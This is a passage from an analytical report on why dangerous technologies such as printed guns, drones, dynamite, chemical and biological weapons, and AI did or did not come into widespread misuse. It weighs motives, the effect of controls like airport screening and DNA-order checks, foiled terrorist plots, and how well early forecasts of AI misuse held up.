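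The same study covered nearly 350,000 crime guns from more than 50 cities over five years, or about 70,000 a year. If the 20 cities accounted for a third of those, printed guns made up about 1.4% of their crime guns in 2024. Everytown's Nick Suplina told the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) that the pattern felt "very familiar" from the early years of kit-built guns. He may be right, but Everytown is a campaign group with reason to stress the comparison, and a tenfold rise from 32 guns is much easier than another from 325.

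Killings with printed guns remain rare. In 2019 a far-right attacker in the German city of Halle carried several homemade guns, some with printed parts. He killed two people, and repeated jams probably saved others. The shooting of Brian Thompson, an American health insurance executive, made printed guns famous in December 2024. Everytown's *Printing Violence* (2025) says the killer's gun had a printed frame and silencer. *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* finds that printed guns are more common among far-right terrorists than among jihadists, and attributes the difference to ideology and geography.

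Schumer was therefore right that criminals would make guns at home. But during the years when printed guns got most of the attention, people made far more untraceable guns from kits of ordinary metal and plastic parts than with 3D printers.

### Whether a quiet first decade is reassuring

All three technologies had a period in which anyone could get them and few people misused them.

| Technology | Became available | Regular misuse began | Lag | What ended it |
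|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | 1867 | 1881 | About 14 years | Politics and policing, after 1900 in most of Europe and after 1920 in the United States |
| Small drones | 2010–2013 | 2016, in wars | 3–6 years | Nothing yet |
| Printed guns | 2013 | About 2019, mostly possession and manufacture | About 6 years | Nothing yet |

The lag between a product's release and its misuse depends heavily on the starting date. Hobbyists flew radio-controlled aircraft for decades before anyone sold a quadcopter, and terrorists hardly used them in the half century before 2010. That record was a poor guide to later misuse, because the older aircraft were hard to fly and few carried cameras. Similarly, during most of the years when printed guns were little misused, the gun available was a fragile single-shot pistol. When a product becomes much cheaper, easier to use or more reliable, its earlier record loses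 most of its value as evidence, and the count of years with little misuse should start again.

Ten years without regular misuse are some reassurance about a new technology, but not much. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that a technology has a 50% chance of eventually coming into regular misuse, and that a third of the technologies that do so go their first ten years without it, as dynamite did. Ten such years then lower the chance from 50% to 25%. If the share is two thirds, as it would be in the table if drones were dated from the first model aircraft, the chance falls only to 40%.

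The 50% chance in that example is made up, and we can't get a better estimate from these three cases because they are famous for their misuse. A forecaster who looked only at them would conclude that misuse always happens eventually, but neither the synthetic poliovirus nor the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus is known to have been used in an attack, more than twenty years after each was made.

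### Added harm or replaced weapons

A count of attacks with a new weapon overstates its effect if the attackers would otherwise have used a different weapon. In the United States, a criminal who prints a pistol could usually have bought or stolen a better one, so most printed guns there probably replace other guns. Murders fell sharply in 2023 and 2024 while police were finding more printed guns. This is consistent with replacement but is weak evidence for it, because printed guns were only about 1% of crime guns, too few to change the national murder total much in either direction.

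Printed guns are more likely to add harm where ordinary guns are scarce. SBS's *Australia has strict gun laws but is now a hotspot* reports that Australian police are finding more homemade firearms, including some that are mostly printed. Some of the owners would presumably have had no gun otherwise, but we can't tell from seizures how many of these owners would have hurt anyone. An older article from 3DPrint.com, *Law Enforcement in Australia, Spain, U.S. and Canada Continue Targeting 3D Printed Guns*, noted that printed guns had not yet played a large part in violence.

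The evidence is mixed on whether drones have increased violence. ACLED recorded more than 185,000 violent events worldwide in 2025, about as many as in 2024, although more groups had drones. Some drone attacks must have replaced attacks with mortars, mines or ambushes. But the total was nearly twice that of 2021, and nobody has worked out how much of the increase drones caused. Better evidence would come from comparing how many people similar armed groups in the same war killed by any means, when some groups had drones and others didn't.

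## Motive: who wanted to misuse a technology, and what they chose instead

Few people who plan violence use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Asal and colleagues report that these weapons featured in 433 of 181,691 terrorist incidents worldwide from 1970 to 2017, or about one in 420. Lack of skill explains part of this, but even groups that could have managed a crude chemical attack have usually chosen something else.

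The biosecurity professionals whom Olvera interviewed think that people who want to cause harm choose the weapon most likely to work, and that for almost any goal this is a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack rather than a virus. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads. Attackers who wanted to protect their own side would need a vaccination programme, which is hard to hide.

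This argument is strongest for attackers who want something specific, such as territory, money or the death of a particular person. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible, and didn't care whom, might see uncontrolled spread as an advantage. The argument therefore needs testing against groups that sought mass death.

### Groups that wanted to kill thousands

Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014) mentions more than 50 reports of al-Qaeda trying to obtain, make or use chemical and biological weapons. Harmouch (2025) finds the same ambition in the group's recent publications. But al-Qaeda used hijacked airliners in its deadliest attack, on 11 September 2001.

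Other attackers have also killed many people by ordinary means. A man with a lorry killed 86 people in Nice in 2016, and a man with guns killed 51 in Christchurch in 2019. Each killed more people than Aum Shinrikyo did in all its sarin attacks. Aum is the main exception to the practitioners' argument, because it kept returning to germs and nerve gas after repeated failures.

Ackerman and colleagues argue that groups with territory to lose, such as Hezbollah and Hamas, have reason to fear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack. Islamic State is a partial exception. It held territory and used chemical weapons anyway, but a coalition was already bombing it, so it had less to lose. *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which compares Islamic State's programme with al-Qaeda's, proposes that use depends on the leaders' decision, the group's access to materials and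 its technical ability. If so, a group with a strong motive can still fail for lack of materials or skill and go back to explosives.

There is some direct evidence that plotters switch weapons. Binder counts 32 CBRN plots since 1990 that the plotters abandoned, and in at least 12 of these cases they went on to plan a conventional attack. In 2016 a couple living in Britain gave up a plan to use ricin and turned to a bomb. In 2017 an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plot, failed to get a bomb onto an airliner, and then went back to the chemical plot before the police stopped it.

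These figures may undercount switching, because some successful bombers may have considered poison first without anyone finding out. Binder also suggests that deterring a CBRN plot might sometimes be a mistake, if the plotters would turn instead to a bomb that was more likely to work.

Ackerman and colleagues give two more reasons why chemical and biological attacks are rare. Most groups depend on supporters or a state sponsor, and such an attack might alienate them. Terrorists also tend to share the public's horror of infection and poison, and a suicide bomber who expects a quick and glorious death may not want a slow one. Both reasons are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. Ackerman and colleagues concede that a group's choice of weapon is very hard to explain without informants or captured members.

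### Which groups seek CBRN weapons

Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer (2012), in *Connections Can Be Toxic*, used public information on terrorist organisations worldwide to test which characteristics were associated with seeking CBRN weapons. Groups were more likely to seek them if they had alliances with other groups or were based in authoritarian countries with fairly strong ties to the world economy. Religious ideology made no significant difference, contrary to what earlier case studies had suggested. START's *New study shows alliances and not religious ideology are key* adds that larger groups were more likely to seek the weapons and that inexperienced groups were less likely to use them.

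The 2012 study treated the whole period as a single observation for each group. In a follow-up, Ackerman and colleagues studied 580 terrorist and insurgent organisations from 1998 to 2007, treating each year of a group's existence as a separate case. Their variables included the wealth and type of government of the home country, and the group's ideology, alliances, rivalries, state support and record of killing. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each variable changes the odds of an event while holding the others constant.

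Alliances were again associated with seeking CBRN weapons. Groups that had more rivals or had killed more people were more likely to seek or use chemical weapons. Religious ideology helped explain which groups sought chemical weapons but did much less to explain which groups used them. State sponsorship had little effect, and any effect it had tended to make use less likely.

These results are based on very few cases. Groups used or tried to use chemical weapons in 0.44% of the group-years. That would be about 25 cases if all 580 groups had existed for the full ten years, but many did not, so the real number must be lower. Only one case involved biological weapons, which was too few to model. The data also begin after Aum's main attacks and leave out people acting alone, who make up more than half of the known chemical and biological perpetrators in a separate database compiled by Ackerman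 and colleagues.

With so few cases, results can change from one study to the next. Asal and colleagues later studied 140 insurgent groups and found that those that attacked cultural sites were more likely to seek CBRN weapons, perhaps because both acts break taboos. But only eight of the groups had attacked such a site. Alliances were again linked to seeking these weapons, but a group's size was not. Allies might supply materials, know-how or a justification for using the weapons, but a group that already wants them may also seek allies who can help.

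Even a strong predictor would have limited use in forecasting. A characteristic that multiplied a group's odds of using chemical weapons by ten would raise its chance in a given year from 0.44% to only about 4%. START also reports that the characteristics of groups that seek CBRN weapons do not necessarily help those groups acquire them.

### Common and rare motives

Many more people want money, sex or power over someone they know than want to kill strangers. The FBI received about 860,000 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of more than $16 billion. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that stalkers targeted 3.4 million Americans aged 16 or over in 2019. One offender can account for many complaints or victims, but the number of offenders must still be very large.

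The Violence Project, an American research group, has identified roughly 200 cases since 1966 in which someone shot and killed four or more people in a public place in the United States. These killers often had a grudge against a particular school or workplace, and people who want to kill thousands at random are rarer still. Cross and Carus (2025) write in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* that the only non-state groups likely to want a pandemic are apocalyptic ones, and that exhaustive searches have found no such groups today.

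Ordinary motives are common even among people who use poisons and germs. Binder's database of 541 people who sought or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons includes 178 with criminal motives, slightly more than the 168 Islamists. The twelve people who acted alone and killed at least five victims each all had criminal motives. Together they killed 203 people, and only one of the twelve is known to have had an advanced education. A smaller database of criminal cases includes many people who attacked the public to punish an employer or harm a business rival.

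Ackerman and colleagues found that over 90% of the perpetrators in their database each killed fewer than five people. Some may have meant to kill more, since a failed attempt at mass murder also leaves few dead. NDU Press (2018) reports a belief that many of the 517 cases then on record were attempted attacks on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. Two cults, the People's Temple and a Ugandan group, were responsible for the two deadliest cases in Ackerman and colleagues' database, and many of the dead were the cults' own members.

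The misuses that became widespread mostly served common motives:

| Usual motive | Misuse | How common it became |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Ransomware | Widespread |
| Sexual exploitation | Sexual deepfakes, and encryption that hides images of child abuse | Widespread |
| Military advantage | Armed drones | Widespread in some wars, rare elsewhere |
| Political intimidation | Dynamite bombings | Regular |
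| Indiscriminate killing | Biological attacks by non-state actors | Rare |

This pattern alone does not show that motive explains the difference, because the misuses that serve rare motives also tend to be the hardest. Attacks that are easy and would still do enormous damage are more informative. Ackerman and colleagues point out that terrorists have seldom attacked chemical plants or spread disease among farm animals, although many groups have the means. They conclude that most violent groups want mass destruction less than analysts assume. Guards and fences may explain some of the restraint at chemical plants, but they are a weaker explanation for farms.

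### States and the Soviet programme

States can afford weapons that terrorists can't, but most have shown little interest in biological ones. Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries with organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, and never more than ten at once. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the only known large-scale use. Britain, France and the United States also chose a substitute, giving up their biological weapons and relying on nuclear ones for deterrence.

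In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons, and then secretly expanded its own programme. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded the country's leaders that the new methods of genetic engineering could produce better weapons. The government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Its scientists made strains of dangerous bacteria that resisted antibiotics, although it is unclear whether any of these strains ended up in a finished weapon. Cross and Carus say the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

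Few people in the West expected anything like this. The treaty had no inspection system, partly because many Western officials thought biological weapons had little military value. In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. The organisers focused on accidents and left biological warfare off the agenda, while Soviet institutes were starting to apply the same methods to weapons.

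American officials voiced suspicions after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Cross and Carus report that a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called misjudging the programme the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. The programme counts as a missed misuse because of its size and the danger it created, although there is no good evidence that the Soviet army used the new weapons in battle.

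Cross and Carus reject the idea that advances in biology will push states into an arms race. They call this technological determinism, the belief that a technology's existence is enough to make people adopt it. They think states have mostly avoided biological weapons more because the weapons have little use on a battlefield than because of the taboo against them. A secret arsenal cannot deter an enemy or bring prestige, and COVID-19 showed how unpredictable a contagious disease can be. They accept that states may still want biological weapons for assassination or sabotage, because such attacks are easy to deny.

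Cross and Carus's main evidence is that biology has advanced enormously without a matching rise in the number of state biological weapons programmes. In April 2025 the US government said that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes and raised concerns about Iran and China. That makes four countries at most, compared with ten in the late 1970s. Cross and Carus add that years of Russian propaganda about supposed American weapons laboratories have not led any other country to start a programme.

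The low count is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cross and Carus themselves say that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect covert programmes, especially small ones. The count also gives a team of fifty people the same weight as an organisation of tens of thousands.

The Soviet case, which they treat as an anomaly, also fits their argument badly, because a new technology helped to create a motive there, through a scientist with access to the country's leaders. By their own account, influential scientists also promoted biological weapons in Britain, Japan, the United States and elsewhere, with only vague ideas of how an army would use them, and some programmes looked for a military purpose after they had begun. Advances in biology don't make an arms race inevitable, but they can give such advocates something new to promote.

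### Whether motives spread

If motives spread easily, the number of people who hold one today would be a poor guide to the future. Criminals do copy each other. In November 1971 a man known as D.B. Cooper hijacked an American airliner, collected a ransom and escaped by parachute, and about fifteen people tried something similar the following year. In 1982 someone killed seven people around Chicago by putting cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. Hundreds of reports of copycat tampering followed, though many turned out to be false.

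The evidence on whether mass killings prompt imitation is more mixed. In 2015 Sherry Towers and colleagues estimated that a mass killing in the United States made another more likely for about 13 days. Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek later examined similar data and found no significant sign of short-term imitation.

Many experts expected Aum's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway to inspire other groups to use chemical and biological weapons. Nearly twenty years later, Ackerman and colleagues found no significant spike in CBRN attacks. The 2001 anthrax letters did inspire imitators, but most of them posted harmless powder. Others have sent toxins such as ricin. Binder mentions five toxin attacks aimed at American presidents since 2012, four of them purely criminal. In these cases people copied the parts of an attack that were frightening but took little skill.

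The effect of rivals that Ackerman and colleagues found is some evidence that groups also try to outdo each other. It is consistent with one successful attack leading competitors to attempt their own. Aum's attack may have been a poor test of this, because it killed far fewer people than the cult had hoped. A biological attack that killed thousands might attract more imitators, but no such attack has happened.

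A tool that makes success more likely could also make people want to misuse it, even without an example to copy. Bitcoin drew many new people into extortion, but most of them presumably wanted money already, and Bitcoin gave them a new way to get it. Ackerman and colleagues think that a group with no wish to cause mass casualties would not develop one just because it came across a chemical or biological agent, though it might use the material for blackmail or sell it. They offer this only as their own view, and they warn elsewhere that past choices of weapon can't predict future ones with any certainty. Their example is that in 1400 hardly anyone could have foreseen that clumsy early firearms would replace the bow.

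Al-Qaeda's experience suggests the opposite. According to Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group became interested in biological weapons partly because its enemies warned that they were easy to make. If that belief could attract interest, a tool that really made the weapons easy to make might attract more. Righetti allows for this by assuming that the share of science graduates who would attempt an attack doubles once AI can coach them through it.

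A new tool's effect on motives probably depends on what else it makes easier. Olvera points out that AI's help with planning and logistics is just as useful to someone preparing a bomb or a cyberattack, so it gives an attacker little new reason to prefer a pathogen. A tool that removed the difficulties specific to biological weapons, without helping bombers, would do much more to weaken the argument that attackers will choose other weapons instead.

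## Enforcement and defence: how much misuse was prevented

Someone with the skill, materials and motive for an attack can still fail because a guard, a shopkeeper or an informer stops them. When a feared attack doesn't happen, either the fear was wrong or the warning led people to prevent the attack. Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill (2010) credit the defences in *30 Terrorist Plots Foiled*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, which counts at least 30 failed plots against the United States since September 11, all but two of them stopped by law enforcement. Mueller and Stewart think experts were too quick to dismiss the possibility that September 11 was an aberration. Both views are consistent with the absence of a second such attack in the following decade.

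Better evidence comes from controls that start on a known date. If a control works, misuse should fall soon afterwards, it should fall further where the control applies than where it doesn't, and attackers shouldn't simply turn to something else. Unfinished plots also help, because they show that somebody was attempting misuse. Evidence this good is scarce. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, found more than 20,000 studies of terrorism, but only seven contained a moderately rigorous evaluation of a counterterrorism programme. The treaties and alliances that may have restrained nuclear states are especially hard to test this way, much harder than airport security.

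### Screening airline passengers

By 5 January 1973, American airlines had to search all passengers and their hand luggage for weapons. The counts below come from *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, in which the economist William Landes studied the effect of these searches. The American counts include failed attempts.

| Period | US hijackings | Per year | Hijackings elsewhere | Per year |
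|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1967 | 8 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| 1968–1972 | 124 | 25 | 174 | 35 |
| 1973 to September 1976 | 11 | 3 | 56 | 15 |

The yearly rate of hijackings fell by 88% in the United States and by about 57% elsewhere. If the American rate had also fallen by 57%, there would have been about 40 US hijackings in the last period instead of 11. This suggests that American measures prevented roughly 29 hijackings, and possibly more, because other countries were tightening their security too.

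Landes's own estimate is larger. He used the years up to 1972 to work out how hijackings responded to the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of sentences. He then projected what would have happened from 1973 without screening and with the chance of capture stuck at its 1972 level. The answer was 41 to 60 additional hijackings. (His conclusion gives 67 as the upper figure, but his cost calculations use 60.)

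Landes also tested the idea that hijacking was a worldwide fad that would have died down anyway, using foreign hijackings to measure the fad's strength. He estimated that halving the fad in the peak years would have cut American hijackings by 15% to 19%, while raising the average chance of capture from 45% to 80% would have cut them by 55% to 63%. American enforcement also had no significant effect on hijackings abroad. If it had merely coincided with the end of a worldwide fad, it should have appeared to reduce hijackings there too.

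It is harder to say how much metal detectors contributed to the fall in hijackings. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba also agreed to extradite or punish hijackers, and some kinds of hijacking were already in decline. In 1969, 96% of American hijackers wanted to go to Cuba, but by 1972 only 25% did, partly because news had spread of how Cuba treated hijackers. Those who copied D.B. Cooper by demanding a ransom and a parachute had given up by the end of 1972, after seventeen failures in a row.

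Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, analysed 828 hijacking attempts around the world before 1986. With other factors held constant, the rate of new attempts fell by about 80% on flights from American airports and by 48% on flights from elsewhere after the measures of early 1973 began. The analysis could not separate the effects of those measures from one another. A less visible tightening of American screening in 1972 had not reduced hijackings of American flights.

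Preventing one hijacking may also have prevented others. Dugan and colleagues report a 1986 estimate by the sociologist Robert Holden that each successful ransom hijacking in the United States led to two more attempts on average. But screening was expensive. Landes estimated its extra cost at $194 million in 1974 dollars, or between $3.2 million and $9.3 million for each hijacking prevented, not counting the time passengers spent queuing.

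### Whether terrorists switched to other attacks

Most American hijackers of the period wanted a free flight or a ransom. The evidence that the 1973 measures reduced hijackings by terrorists is weaker. Dugan and colleagues estimated that hijackings fell by 47% for terrorists and 63% for everyone else. With only 123 terrorist cases, the 47% fall was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between the two estimates. Their conclusion that the measures had no effect on terrorist hijackings therefore overstates the result.

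Terrorists who stopped hijacking aircraft may have taken hostages elsewhere. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993), which used data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges. It also found that fortifying embassies reduced sieges but increased assassinations in the long run. A University of Alabama press release, *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, describes the switch from hijacking as one for one.

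CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, summarises the pooled results of five studies. Tighter airport security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period, and the combined effect was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so their results are far from independent. In *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, Hsu and Apel (2015) ran a more direct test by looking only at groups that had attacked aviation before airports introduced metal detectors. They found that some of the benefits of screening spread to other targets, but some of the violence also moved.

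Screening probably prevented dozens of hijackings by fugitives and extortionists, who had little reason to turn to assassination instead. Its effect on total terrorism is unclear. A long period without hijackings also did not guarantee safety. According to Dugan and colleagues, nobody hijacked a flight from an American airport between 1991 and 1999. The September 11 hijackers then boarded four aircraft with short knives, which the rules allowed at the time.

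### Explosive ingredients and homemade guns

Controls on explosive ingredients have a weaker record. In the early 1970s the authorities in Northern Ireland restricted the strongest fertilisers, and the IRA switched to weaker ones that farmers could still buy. Twenty years later the IRA was setting off fertiliser bombs of about a tonne in London. European Union rules that took effect in 2014 restricted public sales of certain chemicals and required shops to report suspicious customers. Bombers with homemade explosives still killed more than 30 people in Brussels in 2016 and 22 in Manchester in 2017.

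Officials can count the licences they refuse and the suspicious purchases that sellers report. Some of these reports expose a plot. In 2011 a chemical supplier alerted the FBI to an order from a student in Texas who was trying to build a bomb. But nobody has counted the people who gave up because they couldn't get the ingredients.

Evidence from the United States makes it harder to credit these controls with preventing attacks. A fertiliser bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. In 2007 Congress passed a law to regulate sales of the fertiliser, but the Department of Homeland Security never finished the rules needed to carry it out. No bomb in the country has killed nearly as many people since 1995. Many dealers voluntarily stopped selling the fertiliser, which may have helped, but it seems at least as likely that few people wanted to repeat the attack.

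The American rule on homemade guns also has a clear starting date, August 2022. The federal firearms bureau then began treating many gun kits as guns, so sellers had to put serial numbers on them and check buyers' backgrounds. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025. Police recoveries of suspected homemade guns roughly doubled in 2021, then rose by about a third in 2022 and by less than a tenth in 2023, when they reached about 27,000.

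This apparent success has several possible causes. Cities were suing the largest kit maker, which closed in 2024. Some states had introduced their own bans, and gun crime was falling nationwide. Police also recover many guns years after they are sold. Even a proven drop in kit-built guns would not mean fewer shootings, because a person who fails a background check can buy a stolen gun or print one. Recoveries of printed guns were rising over the same years.

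### Soviet nuclear material and DNA orders

The Nunn–Lugar programme, which Congress created in 1991, is the best support for the claim that governments prevented nuclear terrorism. It paid to deactivate more than 7,600 Soviet warheads and destroy more than 900 long-range missiles. It and related programmes also improved locks, fences and record-keeping at nuclear sites. In 1994 American teams flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for twenty or more bombs, out of a poorly guarded plant in Kazakhstan.

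These figures measure work done, but the number of nuclear attacks prevented also depends on whether someone would have stolen the material and sold it to terrorists able to build a bomb. Police have seized stolen plutonium or highly enriched uranium about twenty times since 1992, mostly in small amounts and mostly in the 1990s. Better security may explain the later decline, but Russia's economy and police were also recovering. In nearly all of these cases, nobody had reported the material missing before police found it, so the seizures are a poor guide to how much was stolen.

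A 2005 study by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber offers one useful comparison between scientists who received Western grants and those who didn't. About a fifth of the 602 Russian scientists they surveyed said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those with grants were less likely to say so. This is better evidence than most security programmes have, but the grants were not given at random, and scientists who would consider such a job might not take it.

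DNA-order screening is the least tested of these controls. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Members of an industry group founded in 2009 do this voluntarily, and they say they account for about 80% of the market. In an FBI-approved test by scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 companies shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus that they should have stopped.

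Nobody knows how many attackers the screening has deterred. Aum Shinrikyo's reluctance to buy bacteria from legitimate collections suggests that even an imperfect check can deter people. But the companies say that almost everyone whose order they query is a legitimate researcher. Righetti counts screening and police work among the main barriers to a lone attacker. His model assumes that they stop between a third and two thirds of the people able to make a virus, depending on those people's training, but these figures are judgements. AI companies also struggle to tell how much misuse they prevent by blocking requests and banning accounts, because they seldom learn what a user would have done next.

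### Plots that failed

Studies of foiled plots come closer to showing what enforcement stops, because each case involves a named person and some evidence of intent. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) examined plots to kill people or destroy critical infrastructure, whatever their ideology. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers a longer period but only jihadist plots. RAND's *About the Mass Attacks Defense Toolkit* describes a wider set of cases, including school shootings, in which the attacker endangered or meant to endanger at least four people. Giving Compass, a charity website, summarises the results.

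| Study | Plots | Share stopped | How they came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strom and colleagues | 86, from 1999 to 2009 | 79% | First clue from police or the FBI in about half, the public in 29%, intelligence agencies in 19% |
| START | 121, from 1993 to 2017 | 82%, wholly or partly | Surveillance 36%, informants 29%, tips from the community or family 17% |
| RAND | 640, from 1995 to 2020 | More than half | Tips from the public in about two thirds |

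Many plotters gave themselves away. In 12 of the 68 foiled plots that Strom and colleagues studied, the first clue came when the plotter tried to recruit an informant or undercover agent, and in another 12 a member of the public reported the plot. START found that the authorities learned of 61 of 114 plots while the plotters were still only telling people what they wanted to do. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, argues that precise information from local police work and domestic intelligence stops most plots, and that analysis of scattered data seldom does. Strom and colleagues attribute only three of their cases to such analysis, though their count would miss any successes that were kept secret.

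An attack that needs many helpers and months of preparation is more likely to leak, so elaborate weapons should be riskier for the plotter than a gun. People who work alone are harder to catch. Nearly 30% of the lone plotters in Strom and colleagues' data carried out their attack, compared with 16% of groups. The same applies to unusual weapons, such as the 2001 anthrax letters, which were probably sent by a lone insider.

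The share stopped also depends on which cases the researchers include. Strom and colleagues left out more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental activists, none of which the authorities had foiled. Adding them would lower the share foiled from 79% to about 31%. The higher figure therefore describes crimes that the police treat as a priority.

### Plots that the police helped to create

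Informants can start plots as well as find them. Human Rights Watch (2014) reports that nearly half of more than 500 federal terrorism convictions came from informant-based cases. In one of these cases, a judge said that officials had thought up the crime, supplied the means and "removed all relevant obstacles".

Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk (2015), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases*, tried to measure how often terrorism prosecutions involved entrapment. According to BuzzFeed News' *How The FBI Invents Terror Plots To Catch Wannabe Jihadis*, they found an informant or undercover agent in 317 of 580 cases, and signs of entrapment in most of those 317. Their entrapment figure could be too high because they counted allegations that may have been untrue or exaggerated, or too low because many case files contained little information about what the informant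 did. They also describe extreme positions on both sides of the debate. One report claimed that only 1% of terrorism prosecutions involved real terrorists, while the government's defenders come close to saying that entrapment in a terrorism case is impossible.

START counts 12 plots that the authorities knew about from the beginning and let run to the final stage. In most of them, undercover officers supplied fake weapons and waited for the suspect to use or collect them. Defenders of these stings make a serious argument that someone who tries to set off what he believes is a bomb has shown that he is willing to kill. But many of these suspects might never have got a real bomb, because they had neither the skill nor the contacts. Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk want courts to ask how likely the defendant was to commit the crime without the government's prompting, and counting prevented attacks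 requires the same estimate.

In START's data, the authorities or the public wholly or partly foiled about 99 of the 121 plots. If informants had created half of those 99, excluding those plots would lower the share foiled only from 82% to 69%, but it would halve the number of plots that enforcement really prevented. Even without enforcement, some of the remaining plotters would have lost interest or built a bomb that didn't work. A high rate of foiled plots could therefore mean that enforcement prevented many attacks or fairly few.

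### Official secrecy and the ricin cases

All these studies rely on public sources. Harvard's Belfer Center points out that intelligence successes get less publicity than failures, and that several widely used databases leave out foiled attacks. Officials may keep a case quiet to protect an informant, or charge a suspect with an immigration or weapons offence that never appears in a list of terrorism cases.

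Estimates for the poison ricin show how wide the resulting uncertainty can be. Public cases in the United States average about 0.3 a year, but some experts believe the true number is above ten a year. The gap may be partly due to different definitions of a case. The five toxin attacks aimed at presidents since 2012 would by themselves give a rate close to the public figure, while an expert with police contacts may be counting everyone caught trying to make the poison.

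If the experts are right, there are more than thirty times as many attempts as the public record shows, which lowers the estimate of how dangerous each one is. No one is known to have died from a ricin attack in the United States. At the public record's rate of 0.3 cases a year, there would be about six attempts in twenty years, and six attempts without a death are compatible with each having up to a 39% chance of killing someone. At the experts' rate of ten a year, there would be 200 attempts, and the upper limit falls to 1.5%. The figure of zero deaths is probably more reliable than either count of attempts, because officials would find a death much harder to keep secret than an arrest.

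## What was predicted of AI misuse and what has happened

Detailed forecasts of AI misuse go back only to about 2018, but many of their deadlines have passed. In February 2018, Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper and more common, enable some new ones, and make attacks in general better targeted and harder to trace.

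"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" described both ordinary and bizarre scenarios. Criminals would pose as trusted senders in phishing messages tailored to each victim. Propagandists would post fake videos of political leaders. Ransomware called WannaLaugh would infect hundreds of millions of devices and force tens of millions of people to pay €300 each. A cleaning robot carrying a bomb would recognise a finance minister and kill her.

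At the time, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They cited a survey in which 62% of people at Black Hat, a computer security conference, expected AI to be used for attacks within twelve months. The first widely reported case came in March 2019, when a British energy executive transferred €220,000 at the request of a caller who sounded like his German boss. The company's insurer believed software had produced the voice. The survey prediction was therefore probably a little early, unless earlier AI attacks went unrecognised.

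In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI held back the largest version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It released bigger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay can't explain that, because two graduate students had published their own copy of the full model in August. GPT-2 probably wrote too badly to be useful to criminals, and the kinds of misuse OpenAI feared appeared three or four years later than it had warned.

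Also in February 2019, 31 people from universities, business, the police and government attended a workshop organised by University College London. They rated 18 kinds of AI crime that might occur over the next fifteen years. Impersonation by fake audio or video ranked first. The other crimes in the highest group were terrorist attacks with driverless vehicles, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

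OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious software, but it also found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A trial showed that the limit hardly affected how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be more dangerous.

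The table compares the main predictions with the record up to late 2026.

| Misuse | How forecasters treated it | What happened | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice and video impersonation, tailored phishing | Top group | Widespread | First cases in 2019, common from about 2023 |
| Fake recordings of politicians | Top group | Regular, with little measured effect on results | About as forecast |
| AI-written propaganda | Top group | Widespread, mostly with small audiences | Too early for GPT-2, about right for the 2018 report |
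| Automated hacking | Prominent in 2018, middle group in 2019 | Regular and growing | Later than the five years allowed |
| Sexual deepfakes | Hardly discussed | Widespread | Already under way in 2018 |
| Terrorist attacks with driverless cars or service robots | Prominent in 2018, top group in 2019 | None known | Late for the 2018 report, open until 2034 for the workshop |

Forecasters predicted the kinds of AI misuse well but its scale less well. They gave few probabilities, so most of these predictions cannot be given a Brier score.

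### Elections and propaganda

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The accompanying report cited AI and the large number of elections due that year.

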